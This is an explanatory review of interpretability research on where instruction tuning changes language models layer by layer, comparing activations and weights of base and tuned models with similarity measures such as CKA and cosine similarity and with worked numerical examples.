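# Does instruction tuning mainly change the later layers of language models, and does it teach only superficial instruction-following?

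## Instruction tuning, layers, and the claims in question

Instruction tuning trains a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. Developers start from a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They then train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. This takes far less data than the original training, known as pretraining, but changes the model's behaviour a great deal.

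A language model is a stack of layers, and a common claim is that instruction tuning mainly changes the late ones, nearest the output. People often also claim that tuned models learn what an answer should look like, but not what the instruction means. The first claim is sometimes treated as evidence for the second. Whether it is depends on how a model produces a word and on what researchers measure when they compare a base model with a tuned one.

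### From tokens to a prediction

Given the instruction *Translate "cheese" into French*, a language model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 2 7B, a much-studied model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers update it in turn.

Every layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one: at the end of the instruction, one head might bring in information from "French" and another from "cheese". The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, then transforms each token's vector separately, without access to the others. Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes as

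$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads add, and $f_i^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and call the vectors a layer produces that layer's activations. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers, so a late layer can use the word "French" only if some trace of it is still in the stream.

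After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's final vector by a large matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If "fromage" is two tokens, the model needs two passes to write it.

The vector after layer 30 contains whatever the first 30 layers added. If training changes what layer 5 adds, the difference remains in the stream, and later layers receive a different input, so what they add changes too. The vectors after layer 30 can therefore differ a lot between two models even if layer 30 has the same weights in both.

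### What instruction tuning trains

Given the cheese instruction, a base model may well produce the French word. It may also continue with *Translate "bread" into French*, because on a web page a line like this could easily belong to a list of exercises. Instruction tuning shows the model pairs such as this instruction and the response "Fromage", and adjusts the weights (the numbers that training sets) so that the response becomes more probable. For an instruction $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the quantity to reduce is

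$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Developers usually count only the response tokens, as in this formula, so predicting the instruction correctly doesn't lower the loss. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the loss is otherwise the same kind used in pretraining, cross-entropy. The data is new. The formula doesn't measure understanding, so any adjustment that makes "Fromage" more probable lowers the loss, whether it makes the model use the instruction more fully or rely on a cue such as the word "French".

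Developers also wrap the text in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The template complicates comparisons between the two models, because the base model may hardly have seen these markers, while the tuned model was trained on inputs that contain them. Using or omitting it can change the results considerably. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) gave base and tuned models the same continuations to process and measured how far the provisional predictions of late layers lie from a model's final prediction. This distance was larger in the tuned models by 1.18 nats (a unit of information) with the template and by 0.55 without it. Removing the template therefore eliminated more than half of the difference, but not all of it.

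A larger complication is that most released models have gone through more than instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preferred and rejected answers without that second model. Many developers also add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Post-training refers to all of these stages, of which instruction tuning is usually the first.

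Comparing a base model with the released chat model therefore measures the combined effect of these stages, and rarely the effect of instruction tuning alone. When choosing models for *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) surveyed widely used families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. They found that most either had no version trained only on instruction data or had a released version that combined several training methods. They settled on Mistral 7B and the OLMo 2 family.

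The developers of OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, three of the models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage, so the effects of the stages can be studied separately. For OLMo 2 7B, there is one checkpoint after instruction tuning, one after DPO and one after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3, however, comes in a "Think" version for explicit reasoning and an "Instruct" version for conversation, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the supervised training of the Instruct version starts from the supervised Think checkpoint, not from the base model. Comparing the first Instruct checkpoint with the base model therefore shows the combined effect of two rounds of supervised training.

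Researchers can also do the tuning themselves. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, trained Llama 2 7B on Flan, a collection of more than 60 language datasets rephrased as instructions. This isolates the effects of instruction tuning, but a model trained on tasks like sentiment classification and paraphrase detection differs from the chat assistants people use.

### Where the late-layer claim comes from

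The late-layer claim goes back to 2020 studies of BERT, an earlier Google model, and its relatives. BERT was pretrained largely to fill in hidden words, and it does not write answers. Researchers fine-tuned it for one task at a time, usually adding a small output layer for that task.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They took 5,000 tokens and calculated how similar each pair's representations were in a given layer, before and after fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of similarities means that the tokens' relative similarities in that layer did not change.

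For MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The grammar task partly broke the pattern, with changes beginning as early as layers 4 and 5. So the depth of the change depended on the task, even in the work that made the claim familiar.

Merchant and colleagues thought similarity scores were not enough, because a large change in activations may not matter for the task. They therefore kept the weights of the lower layers fixed ("froze" them) and trained the rest. On MNLI, accuracy held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, performance fell significantly when they trained three or fewer layers.

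Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, found the same concentration near the top in BERT and in XLNet, a related model, on four classification tasks. They froze layers at either end:

| BERT on MNLI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All layers trained | 84.05% |
| Bottom six layers frozen | 84.00% |
| Top six layers frozen | 82.53% |

Freezing the bottom half of the layers lowered the score by almost nothing, which fits the claim, but freezing the top half lowered it by only about one and a half points. When the top layers, which normally changed most, could not change, changes in the lower layers largely made up for it. The changes in the higher layers are also large only relative to those in the lower layers. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), the higher layers still correlated with their original versions at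 more than 0.5 after fine-tuning.

For several years there was little evidence from other kinds of model. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) has since measured the pattern in 15 models, including text generators with up to 6.9 billion parameters and two networks that are not transformers. Activations changed more towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, perhaps partly because the training signal enters at that end. The pattern therefore looks like a general feature of fine-tuning. The results are less informative about instruction tuning in particular, because the study did not include it and instead used objectives such as predicting the next token of plain text and matching two views of the same sentence.

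The claim also fits the intuition that early layers process the text's meaning and late layers select the output words. Some evidence supports this. Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried to predict the next token directly from the output of each intermediate layer. In OLMo 2 32B, accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose to over 60% within the last 14. The low early scores show only that any information the first 50 layers have about the answer is not yet in a form this method can read.

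Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, give a different reason to think that depth corresponds to stages of processing. They passed 2,048 web texts through 24 models and recorded, for every layer, which texts had the most similar activations. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the same Llama model shared none of its ten with layer 10. Models from different companies therefore seem to go through a similar sequence of stages, but it is less clear what those stages are. Many of the neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which does not suggest parsing, and Wolfram and Schein found no obvious common feature among the neighbours at layer 30.

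### Three questions

The claims about instruction tuning involve three separate questions: where tuning changes the model, whether that change produces the new behaviour, and whether the behaviour is shallow. Even if late layers choose words and instruction tuning changes late layers, tuning may change more than the choice of words.

Two invented cases show why they need separate answers. Suppose a developer tunes a 32-layer model but allows only layer 5 to change. Layer 5 learns to add a small signal that marks the text as a request. The 27 layers above it keep their old weights, but their input is now different, and each layer increases the difference from the base model's activations. A comparison of activations would find the largest change at layer 32, even though tuning changed only layer 5. Replacing the late layers with the base model's would have no effect, because their weights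 are identical. If the developer restores the old layer 5, however, the model goes back to writing lists of exercises.

Now suppose that only the last four layers change, and that exchanging them with the base model's layers switches the new behaviour on and off. The change is then both late and the cause of the new behaviour. Suppose also that the base model's middle layers already represented which word the user wanted translated and into which language. The old late layers used this information to continue the worksheet, while the new ones use it to answer. The model writes "Käse" when asked for the German word, and "seven" when asked how many letters the French word has. Its behaviour is not shallow, because its answers depend on what the instruction says.

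The opposite combination is also possible. Tuning could change all 32 layers and still teach the model only to translate any quoted word when "French" appears nearby. That model would pass the original test but answer "fromage" to the question about the number of letters.

Part of the confusion comes from similar terms with different meanings. Merchant and colleagues called a change "shallow" when it was confined to the top few layers. Superficial instruction-following means giving acceptable answers by relying on cues, such as the expected answer format, without using what the instruction says. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches style and format. The model that answers "seven" could fit that hypothesis, since its knowledge of French came from pretraining, and still follow instructions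 in a way that is not superficial.

The questions also require different evidence. Comparing activations or weights can show where two models differ, but researchers have to intervene to show that a difference matters, for instance by freezing layers or exchanging them between models. To find out whether the behaviour is shallow, they have to change the instruction and see whether the answer changes too.

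Researchers don't agree on where the "late" layers begin. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen divide the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B into three groups. The last group, in which the model refines its activations towards a specific task, runs from layer 16 to layer 32 and covers slightly more than half the model. Zhao, Gong and colleagues treat roughly the last 20% of layers as the final group and those between 20% and 80% of the depth as the middle. In a 32-layer model, their final group would begin at about layer 26. Layer 20 would therefore be late by the first division and middle by the second, so one study's finding about "the middle layers" and another's about "the late layers" may concern the same part of the network.

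## Comparing the activations of base and tuned models layer by layer

To see where tuning changes a model, researchers can give the base and tuned versions the same text and compare the vectors that each layer produces. These studies mostly find the largest differences near the output, though the size of the difference depends greatly on the text. One of the more detailed studies instead finds the most significant change in the middle of the network. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

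### Scoring the similarity of two layers

The simplest score is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It suits a base model and its tuned version because tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each coordinate begins with the same role in both. Models trained separately from scratch don't share coordinates, so researchers compare them using scores based on how each layer arranges a whole set of inputs.

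Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common one. Take $n$ inputs, write the vectors from one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from the other layer as the rows of $Y$, and subtract the mean of each column. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives the linear version of the score as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

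where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes out of a more intuitive procedure: for each layer, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, then measure how well the two tables match. The score is 1 if one table is simply a multiple of the other.

Suppose a layer of the base model produces the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) for three inputs, and consider two things that tuning might do to them:

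| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | CKA with base | Average cosine with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate doubled | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (−2, −1) | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The columns already have a mean of zero. For the base vectors,

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lVert X^\top X \rVert_F = \sqrt{10}$$

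A rotation doesn't change any dot product between inputs, so the numerator is 10, the denominator is $\sqrt{10} \cdot \sqrt{10}$, and CKA stays at 1. Doubling the first coordinate does change the arrangement:

$$Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{25}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{76}} = \frac{25}{\sqrt{760}} \approx 0.91$$

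CKA ignores rotations by design, because the choice of axes is arbitrary when comparing unrelated models. But a rotation can matter between a base model and its tuned version, because the next layer's weights fit the old coordinates. Unless those weights change to match, the next layer will compute something quite different from a rotated vector. A CKA of 1 therefore doesn't prove that tuning left a layer's output unchanged.

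Wolfram and Schein's comparison of neighbouring texts uses a score called mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity. Let $N_k^f(x)$ be the $k$ inputs whose activations in layer $f$ are closest to those of input $x$. For two layers $f$ and $g$ and a set of inputs $D$,

$$M_k(f, g) = \frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left| N_k^f(x) \cap N_k^g(x) \right|$$

This score is the average share of neighbours on which the two layers agree. If they agree on seven of a text's ten neighbours, that text contributes 0.7. Wolfram and Schein calculate that with $k = 10$ and 2,048 texts, random neighbours would agree at a rate of 10 in 2,047, or about 0.005, so even a modest score is far above chance. The score uses distance only to choose the neighbours. If tuning moved a group of texts far from the rest but kept the same neighbours within the group, the score would not change.

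High similarity can also hide changes that matter. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the cosine similarity between activations before and after supervised tuning remains very high. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each vector down into a small number of features from a large learned list, and found that the features differed significantly. Most of a vector may stay the same while the small part that changes determines which features are active, so a cosine similarity of 0.98 doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour has changed.

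### Web text and instructions

In an appendix, Wolfram and Schein used their score to compare the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, with those of its tuned version at the last token of each text. On web texts, mostly news articles, each layer of the tuned model closely matched the corresponding layer of the base model, all the way to the output. On IFEval, a set of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, the later layers were much less similar.

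Each model's weights were the same in both tests, so the difference in the later layers depends on the input. It appears when the input calls for the behaviour that tuning trained. This fits what the models do at the last token. Both predict the next word of an unfinished news article, but at the end of a request the tuned model begins an answer, which the base model may not do.

Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may have functions that instruction tuning particularly affects, while early layers handle grammar and other parsing that both models need. The developers could also have trained only the later layers, and Wolfram and Schein do not claim to know the cause. Their analysis covers one pair of models, and the released tuned model may reflect more than supervised instruction tuning.

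Figures for a larger pair come from *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), which compares Qwen2.5 32B, a 64-layer base model, with several tuned versions. The inputs were 100 questions about medical procedure codes, such as what code 87.15 describes, and 100 statements that give the answer ("contrast radiogram of sinus"). The scores are cosine similarities to the base model at the last token:

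| Tuned version | Input | Layers 1–21 | Layers 22–43 | Layers 44–64 | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Questions | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.938 | 0.729 (layer 64) |
| Instruct | Statements | 0.994 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.871 (layer 64) |
| Distilled | Questions | 0.911 | 0.718 | 0.789 | 0.634 (layer 36) |
| Distilled | Statements | 0.955 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.778 (layer 64) |

For the instruct version, similarity falls with depth, most sharply at the end. Without layer 64, the last third would average about 0.95 on questions. Activations also changed more for questions than for statements. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* interprets this as a sign that post-training refines how a model understands questions and leaves its stored facts mostly unchanged. A simpler possible explanation is that the model has to start answering at the last token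 of a question, but not at the last token of a complete statement.

The distilled version is a counterexample to the claim that supervised tuning always changes the later layers most. Its developers trained it on questions paired with responses written by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The activations for questions changed most in the middle third, with the lowest similarity score at layer 36, and then became somewhat more similar to the base model's again. The content of the responses may matter, since long chains of reasoning are a very different training target from short answers.

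Results also vary between model families. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) calculated CKA between corresponding layers of base and tuned models on questions about gender, religion, nationality and race. The score was at least 0.97 for the LLaMA and Gemma 3 models. Gemma 2 9B, which Wolfram and Schein examined, was the least similar to its base version, with an average above 0.93, so their pair seems to differ more than most. An average over layers can hide a late drop. In a 42-layer model, for example, 36 layers at 0.98 and six at 0.65 also average 0.93.

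*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) examined something more specific, a direction in the activations associated with the use of analogy, and found that its similarity between base and tuned versions varied much more across models. For Qwen models, the cosine similarity peaked above 0.93. For Gemma 2 models of three sizes, the highest value for any combination of layers was between 0.37 and 0.66, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.30. A result for one pair of models is therefore weak evidence about instruction tuning in general.

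All of these comparisons use text that the tuned model did not generate, but in use it spends much of its time processing its own answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how a base model and its tuned version represent eight properties of a text. When the tuned model processed text it had not generated, its directions for seven of the eight properties agreed with the base model's, with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.74. When it processed its own output, all eight similarities were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. Comparisons that stop at the end of the prompt could therefore miss much of the change that tuning makes.

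### Where task-specific information appears

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, who divided Llama 2 7B into the three groups of layers mentioned earlier, wanted to know at what depth a model's activations contain the information that a particular task needs. They compared both the base model and the tuned model with a set of specialist models.

They first tuned Llama 2 7B on all of the Flan tasks together for up to 100,000 steps, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. Then they made more than 60 control models, each a copy of Llama 2 7B trained on a single task for up to 10,000 steps. For each task and each layer, they took the activations at the last token of the instruction and used CKA to compare the control model with the base model and with the multi-task model. They reasoned that a model trained only on translation must have developed the activations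 translation needs, so another model with similar activations probably has the same information.

The base model closely resembled the control models in early layers, but the resemblance weakened steadily towards the output. Similarity also varied widely between tasks. It stayed high for sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, commonsense reasoning and factual questions, which suggests that pretraining had already prepared the model for these tasks. It was low for translation, summarisation, reading comprehension and a few others.

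The multi-task model had a different profile, from which Zhao, Ziser and Cohen derived their three groups:

- In layers 1 to 9, the "shared" layers, it was less similar to many of the control models than the base model was. They conclude that training on many tasks at once produces more general activations here.
- In layers 10 to 15, the "transition" layers, it became highly similar to all of the control models.
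- In layers 16 to 32, the "refinement" layers, the similarity remained high, though somewhat less so.

Other measurements showed the same boundary. Between layers 10 and 15, the activations for different kinds of task formed more distinct clusters in the tuned model than in the base model. The number of dimensions required to account for 99% of the variation in activations was about the same in both models in earlier layers, but became higher in the tuned model in these layers. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen conclude that the most significant transformation occurs in the middle of the network.

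This is consistent with the finding that late activations differ most. For many tasks, the base model no longer closely resembles the control models in the late layers, but the tuned model still does. The tuned model must therefore differ from the base model there too, and probably by more than in the middle layers. Task-specific information first becomes prominent in the transition layers, but the distance from the base model can be greatest in other layers.

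The result for the first nine layers also counts against the idea that tuning leaves early layers untouched. The control models' activations had barely changed from the base model's at that depth, so if the multi-task model was less similar to the control models, it had probably changed more. It is less clear whether its activations were more general. It could train for ten times as many steps as a control model, and longer training might have caused some of the same change without making the activations more general.

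Zhao, Ziser and Cohen could not find any transition layers on seven kinds of task held out of the training data, including mathematics problems and word sense disambiguation. The tuned model was again less similar to the control models in the lower layers and more similar in the higher ones, but the results varied too much between tasks to place a boundary. The three-part division therefore describes how this model handles tasks it was trained on. Following unfamiliar instructions, which is the main purpose of instruction tuning, may work differently. They also caution that they studied a single 7-billion-parameter model, and that LoRA may not reproduce all the changes that full training would cause.

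### How an added instruction changes attention

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares attention patterns in Meta's original LLaMA base model and two tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. These patterns show how much weight a model gives to earlier words when it processes each word. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 instructions with responses generated by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 user-shared ChatGPT conversations. Both were tuned through supervised training, so comparing them with LLaMA comes closer to isolating the effect of instruction tuning than comparisons with commercial chat models do.

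The inputs were sentences from five English articles on science and technology. Gao and colleagues first ran each sentence through a model on its own, then again after the words "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:". They kept only the attention between words of the original sentence and averaged it over all the heads in a layer. If $A_i$ is the attention from word $i$ without the instruction and $B_i$ the attention with it, the difference for a sentence is

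$$D(A, B) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_i \,\|\, B_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B_i \,\|\, A_i) \right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The score is zero if the instruction makes no difference to how the model processes the sentence. To judge what counts as a large value, they compared two releases of Vicuna 13B that had the same training data and only minor differences in training, and used the divergence between them as a reference.

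All three models exceeded the reference, especially in the earlier layers. Even the base model, LLaMA, processed a sentence differently when an instruction came before it. The effect weakened in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew stronger in those of Alpaca and Vicuna. As a control, Gao and colleagues replaced the instruction with five random words ("Cigarette first steel convenience champion"), which did not produce the same rise in the tuned models. The tuned models' sensitivity in deeper layers therefore depends partly on the content of the added words, not only on the length of the input.

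Direct comparisons of LLaMA with its tuned versions on the same sentences showed mostly small differences. Only Vicuna 13B differed from LLaMA by more than the reference value, and it did so with or without an instruction before the sentence. Tuning seems to have had little effect on how the models distribute attention in general, but it changed how far into the network an instruction continues to affect how the model processes the sentence after it.

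This measure excludes attention to the instruction itself, so it can't show whether a late head attends to "German" when the model chooses its first word. Averaging over heads can also hide a large change in one of them. A control with random words doesn't separate understanding an instruction from recognizing its form, because a model that reacted to any sentence beginning with "Please" might produce the same rise. A stricter test would replace one instruction with another of the same form and check whether the late layers respond differently.

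### Why the answers differ

Studies disagree partly because they compare the tuned model with different things. A direct comparison with the base model measures how far tuning has moved the activations, whether the cause is a new answer format, a different tone or better use of the instruction. Comparing the tuned model with single-task models picks out changes that those models share. A general shift towards polite, complete answers would therefore have little effect on the score if single-task training didn't encourage it. Direct comparisons tend to find the largest change near the output. Wolfram and Schein found this on IFEval, as did Zhao, Gong and colleagues in models tuned only on instruction data, where CKA dropped in the final layers. The comparison with single-task models located the change in layers 10 to 15.

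The input matters at least as much. If Wolfram and Schein had tested only web text, they would have concluded that tuning barely changes the activations at any depth. The Flan instructions, which use ten fixed phrasings per dataset, also differ from IFEval prompts, and both are unlike a conversation.

The choice of token also affects the result. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, like Wolfram and Schein, used the last token of the input, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. Training usually computes the loss only on the response, so this is the first position whose prediction is trained directly. Averaging over all tokens makes a change there look smaller. If a prompt has 50 tokens and tuning turns the last vector by 90 degrees but leaves the other 49 unchanged, the average cosine similarity is still 0.98. Gao and colleagues measured attention across every word of the sentence, so their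 result is better evidence of how the model reads the text than of how it starts to reply.

Using the last token also has a disadvantage, because its identity can dominate the score. When Wolfram and Schein gave models random strings of characters, strings with the same last few characters, such as "Uc", were neighbours in early and late layers. Two models can share such neighbours without having much else in common. A chat template removes this cue, because every prompt then ends with the same markers, but some of the measured difference may then reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with those markers. Omitting the template is fairer to the base model but tests the tuned model outside the conditions it was trained for. Zhou's measurements showed that this choice can greatly change the size of an effect in the late layers.

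### Differences that late layers inherit

Even a study that used the right text, token and template would face a more basic limitation: a late difference may have begun in a much earlier layer. Let $h_B^l$ and $h_T^l$ be the activations of the base and tuned models after layer $l$, and let $u_B^l$ and $u_T^l$ be what that layer adds in each model, given its input. The difference between the two models after layer $l$ is then

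$$h_T^l - h_B^l = \underbrace{h_T^{l-1} - h_B^{l-1}}_{\text{already there}} + \underbrace{u_T^l(h_T^{l-1}) - u_B^l(h_T^{l-1})}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{u_B^l(h_T^{l-1}) - u_B^l(h_B^{l-1})}_{\text{changed input}}$$

Comparing the base and tuned models' activations after a layer measures the sum of three terms: the difference that already existed before the layer, the effect of the layer's own new weights, and the change in the output of the base model's layer when it is given the tuned model's input. Only the second term is evidence that tuning changed this layer.

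In the invented model in which tuning changes only layer 5, the second term is zero in every later layer. Suppose the difference after layer 5 has size 1 and each later layer increases it by 5%. After layer 32 it has grown to $1.05^{27}$, or about 3.7, although tuning changed none of those 27 layers. The effect on a similarity score depends on what happens to the rest of the vector. If the whole vector also grows by 5% per layer, the difference remains the same fraction of it and cosine similarity need not fall, so inheritance doesn't always produce a late peak.

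Differences carried over from earlier layers can also shrink. In the distilled Qwen model, the activations for questions were less similar to the base model's in the middle third of the layers than in the last third. Later layers may have reduced the difference because both models were predicting similar next words, or because different questions produced more similar changes near the output. The similarity scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

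The same uncertainty affects the other results. On IFEval, Gemma's early layers might encode that a text is a request in a signal too small to change which texts are neighbours, and the late layers might then use that signal to produce a different prediction. The stronger late attention effects in Alpaca and Vicuna could also come from changes in earlier layers, since a layer calculates its attention from the vectors it receives. Even the transition that Zhao, Ziser and Cohen found at layers 10 to 15 may depend on the changes they observed in the first nine. None of these three studies ran the base and tuned versions of a layer on the same input vector, which would separate the layer's own contribution from the effect of changes in earlier layers.

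In ordinary task fine-tuning, the layers that change most can differ greatly from the layers that matter most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. CKA between the original and fine-tuned models, calculated over individual tokens, fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. This matches the late drop that *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) reported for ALBERT, a relative of BERT.

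Li and colleagues then used edge attribution patching to estimate which connections inside the fine-tuned models mattered for each task. This method approximates how much the score for the correct answer would change if one connection carried the signal from a damaged input, such as a review with its sentiment words masked. They checked the estimates by replacing the signals in the 400 highest-ranked connections. In Llama 2 7B, this reduced performance on question answering by 84%, compared with 52% for 400 random connections. The important components clustered in a few layers, mostly not the ones whose activations had changed most.

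This is good evidence against inferring importance from a similarity curve, but it doesn't show that the late changes were unimportant. Li and colleagues measured what the fine-tuned model relies on to do the task, including anything it learned before fine-tuning. An attention head that finds the answer in a passage might be essential even if fine-tuning barely changed it. Its importance wouldn't show which changes made the fine-tuned model better than the original.

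## How much the weights change at each depth, and why

A layer's activations can change because earlier layers changed, but its weights change only if training changes them. Comparing the weights of a base model and its tuned version therefore excludes differences inherited from earlier layers. In most of the released models that researchers have compared this way, post-training changed the weights by similar amounts at every depth, without a clear concentration near the output, so some of the rise in activation differences in later layers is probably accumulated from earlier ones. The size of a weight change is harder to interpret, because a small change can ruin a model and a very large one can leave its behaviour unchanged.

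### Measuring a change in weights

Let $W_B$ be a weight matrix in the base model and $W_T$ the same matrix after tuning. Researchers can report the absolute change or divide it by the size of the original matrix to get the relative change:

$$\text{absolute} = \lVert W_T - W_B \rVert_F, \qquad \text{relative} = \frac{\lVert W_T - W_B \rVert_F}{\lVert W_B \rVert_F}$$

Layers differ in norm, so the two measures can rank them differently. Take two invented layers:

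| | Norm before tuning | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Layer B | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

Layer A's weights changed twice as much as layer B's in absolute terms, but layer B's changed five times as much in relative terms. If A were an early layer and B a late one, the claim that late layers change most would be true in relative terms but false in absolute terms. Absolute change more closely reflects how much a layer's contribution to the residual stream changes, while relative change shows how far the layer's weights have moved relative to their original size.

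The measured change also depends on which parameters in a layer are averaged. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) averages the relative change of every matrix and vector in a layer and gets 4.5% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) includes only the attention and MLP matrices and gets 7.8% for the same pair of models. Each Qwen2.5 layer has seven of these large matrices and five small vectors. If the vectors hardly changed, averaging over all twelve would turn 7.8% into about 4.5%, so the two figures probably describe the same change.

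Neither measure shows whether the model behaves differently. The neurons (hidden units) in an MLP have no fixed order, so shuffling them along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the layer computes. When Wang did this to one layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the layer's output stayed the same to within rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its MLP weights and those of the tuned model fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Comparing base and tuned weights is still informative because ordinary tuning doesn't shuffle neurons.

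### What released models show

Wang compared eight base models with their tuned versions. Almost no tensor (a single weight matrix or vector) came through post-training intact. In Qwen2.5 7B, 2 of 339 tensors were identical before and after, both of them small vectors, and in Llama 3.1 8B none of 291 were. The size of the change varied widely:

| Base and tuned pair | Layers | Mean relative change | Range across layers |
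|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 |

The amount of change varies much more between models than between layers of one model. Llama 3.2 1B changed about 26 times as much as Mistral, while the most changed layer in Llama 3.1 8B changed only about a quarter more than the least changed one. These figures support order-of-magnitude comparisons, but not finer ones. An appendix gives Mistral's mean as 0.016 rather than 0.006, without explaining the difference.

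A nearly flat profile of weight changes across depth is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training mainly rewrites the late layers. It fits better with small changes in every layer whose effects accumulate in the activations.

Two of the eight pairs have a more distinct profile. In one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, the first and last layers changed most. Wang tested the effect of these changes by moving one layer at a time from its tuned weights towards its base weights and measuring how well the model still predicted Wikipedia text. Moving the last layer raised the loss by up to 2.76 nats and moving the first raised it by about 0.15, while moving any of the 14 layers between them had almost no effect. In four other pairs, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, moving a single layer never raised the loss by more than 0.0062 nats. The test used plain text, on which base and tuned models make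 similar predictions, so it can't show which layers are responsible for following instructions.

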